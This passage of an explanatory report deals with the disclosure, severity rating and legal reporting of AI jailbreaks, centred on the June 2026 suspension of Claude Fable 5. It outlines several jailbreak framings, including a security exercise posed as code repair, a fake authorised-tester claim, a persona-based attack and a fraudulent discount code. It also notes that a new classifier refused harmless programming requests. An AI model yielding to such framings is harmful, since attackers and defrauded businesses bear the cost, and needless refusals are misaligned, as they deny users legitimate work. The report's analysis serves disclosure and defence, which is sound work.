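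The agreements have a legitimate purpose, since a criminal could use a published method before the developer fixes the weakness. Software companies and researchers long ago settled on a compromise in which the researcher keeps quiet for a few months and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the same practice. Under the present agreements, a developer can have complete records of a serious jailbreak and keep it secret indefinitely.

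The furniture shop is in a different position from these researchers. It can report an attack to its provider, which may be able to improve the model or its filters, but the provider may have little interest in a trick that works only because of the shop's own system prompt. If the shop then told no one else, other retailers would not be warned.

### The case against reporting every attempt

A regulator that received a report of every attempted jailbreak would learn very little from most of them. In the million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected, people sent seven well-known jailbreak prompts 9,845 times. A separate report on each would have made any new or dangerous method hard to find among thousands of reports of old ones. Automatically reporting every alarm could be worse. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, and the regulator would mostly be reading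 about innocent customers.

This is a strong argument against reporting each attempt individually, but a weaker one against reporting confirmed successes, which are far fewer. It hardly applies to totals. The shop could publish one line a year stating how many conversations it checked, how many jailbreaks it confirmed and how many of those caused a loss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for providers, in which an independent body would receive reports, grade them against a common standard, coordinate fixes, and publish how often each model was jailbroken, how badly, and how long the developer took to respond.

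Most organisations that disclose nothing are therefore withholding more than the argument about overload can justify. But they need a way to measure severity to separate serious cases from trivial ones, and in June 2026 a dispute over a single jailbreak showed how important that measurement can be.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with filters meant to stop people using it to attack computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got the model to identify weaknesses in software. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they did this by presenting a security exercise as a request to repair code.

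ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night and at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

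On the evening of 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the severity the same day. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, previously known weaknesses, and had found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence and no details of the security concern. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. A source familiar with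 the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic disclosed in a later account, but not in its first statement, that Fable 5 had in one case also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get easily. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

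The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also refused more harmless programming requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions before the suspension. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Because the safeguards had changed, the government's decision does not settle who was right about the original jailbreak.

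### What the suspension may do to the incentive to disclose

The effect on other companies has to be inferred. A developer that followed these events could conclude that a report of one narrow jailbreak can lead to its best product being taken off the market within a day. It might then show such reports to fewer people, insist on stricter non-disclosure agreements or describe jailbreaks as routine bugs. A cloud company that earns money from the same model might also hesitate to call the government. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House, which could mean more disclosure or more caution about what they put in writing.

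If the government is right that Anthropic's dismissive response caused the suspension, however, developers can protect themselves by reporting jailbreaks early and fixing them quickly. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and has opened a channel for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, and Anthropic has not opened an equivalent for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the two kinds of jailbreak do not obviously differ in risk.

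The episode will most plausibly lead large developers to tell governments more in private, with less change in what they tell the public. Testing this would require counts of private and public reports from before and after June. The episode should have little effect on the furniture shop, because no government is likely to treat its assistant as a threat to national security.

Amazon's researchers knew about the jailbreak because they had carried it out, and the public heard about it because the government's response made a popular product unavailable, so content logs had little to do with the disclosure.

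### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

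The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four factors, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
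| Breadth | The technique works on one weakness only | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

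Suppose a user claims that an online shop has hired them to test its website. The model should refuse without proof, but it accepts the claim and points out a weakness in the login page. If a free scanning tool would have found the same weakness, the jailbreak adds no capability and is classed as CJS-0.

Now suppose no other tool could have found the weakness. Capability gain could then score as high as 4. Breadth is zero if the trick works only on this weakness, ease of weaponisation is high because the model answered at once, and discoverability is zero if the user has told only the developer and kept the method secret. Assessors add these scores to get a provisional level, which they might raise if thousands of other websites use the same login software. The user's trick and the safeguard's failure are the same in both versions, but only the second would count as serious.

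The rating also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it just before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today is CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

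If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would apparently have been rated CJS-0 too. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's choice of models for the comparison. The company that drew up the scale had just lost its best product over a jailbreak that the scale would rate as informational. That is a good reason to have somebody other than the developer do the scoring, though it does not make the method wrong.

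The scale also would not help to count the jailbreaks that trouble ordinary deployers, because it covers cyberattacks. Anthropic places fraud and scams outside the scope of the classifiers that the scale accompanies. A customer who uses an invented discount code to trick the furniture shop out of thousands of pounds may not have given any attacker a new ability to break into computers.

### From draft scale to industry framework

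In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework scores four similar components from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and limits how far the other scores can change the rating.

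The Forum says that companies should deal with a jailbreak rated zero through ordinary security practices and platform policies, and that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless or can be ignored. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so the industry still has no settled standard.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), from the security company 0DIN, describes a different scale, which scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based largely on how much prohibited content the model produces, in areas such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. A jailbreak that produced complete instructions already available in any library could score highly on such a scale but would score nothing on a test of capability gain. Two organisations could therefore confirm the same kind of jailbreak, and one would report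 it as serious while the other dismissed it as minor.

### Which jailbreaks companies must report by law

European and American laws require some companies to report AI incidents, but the duties below depend mainly on harm, and a successful jailbreak alone does not trigger any of them.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
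| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | August 2025; the Commission can enforce the duty from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
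| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The furniture shop's assistant is not normally high-risk, so neither the shop nor its supplier would have to report a discount fraud under this article.

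Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An operation like GTG-1002, in which a persona-based attack led Claude to help break into real organisations, might qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach.

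The same operation would probably not have been reportable in California. SB 53 requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents". These are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) or by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The deception category does not require harm, but it does not cover a user's jailbreak. New York's amended law largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

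The US government suspended the model over Amazon's bypass, but Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report it under any of the four rules. As Anthropic described it, the bypass had harmed nobody, so it would not have met their thresholds.

Laws that don't mention AI can also require a report. If a shop's jailbroken assistant reveals customers' addresses, European data protection law normally gives the shop 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority would record a leak of personal data, but might not record that a jailbreak caused it.

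A report to an authority may also stay out of public view. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A researcher counting public cases could miss an incident that a company reported fully and on time.

### How incident databases collect their cases

Researchers who want to count AI incidents usually start with public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts links to published reports from anyone. Its editors check them and group those that describe the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and group news articles. An incident normally has to appear in the news, or at least on a public web page, before either database can count it.

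Incident databases that rely on news reports favour famous companies and entertaining failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small shops and ten famous companies each confirm one jailbreak in a year. If journalists write about one in 500 of the small shops' cases and half of the famous companies', a database built from their articles would contain two cases from small shops and five from famous companies, and would miss the other 1,003. A reader might conclude that large companies are the main victims, although small shops had 99% of the jailbreaks.

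Grouping reports can also hide repeated attacks. When the Chevrolet dealership's visitors copied the first customer's trick, all their attempts could reasonably belong to one entry. Because a database is designed to record that something happened, a jailbreak that one person used once is recorded in much the same way as one that thousands of people used.

Some newer channels do not depend on the press. MITRE, the organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, runs a scheme that lets companies share anonymised accounts of AI incidents with one another. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a concrete first step but note that it depends on developers choosing to take part.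 It is also designed for people who have found a weakness, so a deployer that had confirmed 40 uses of a known jailbreak would have no new weakness to submit.
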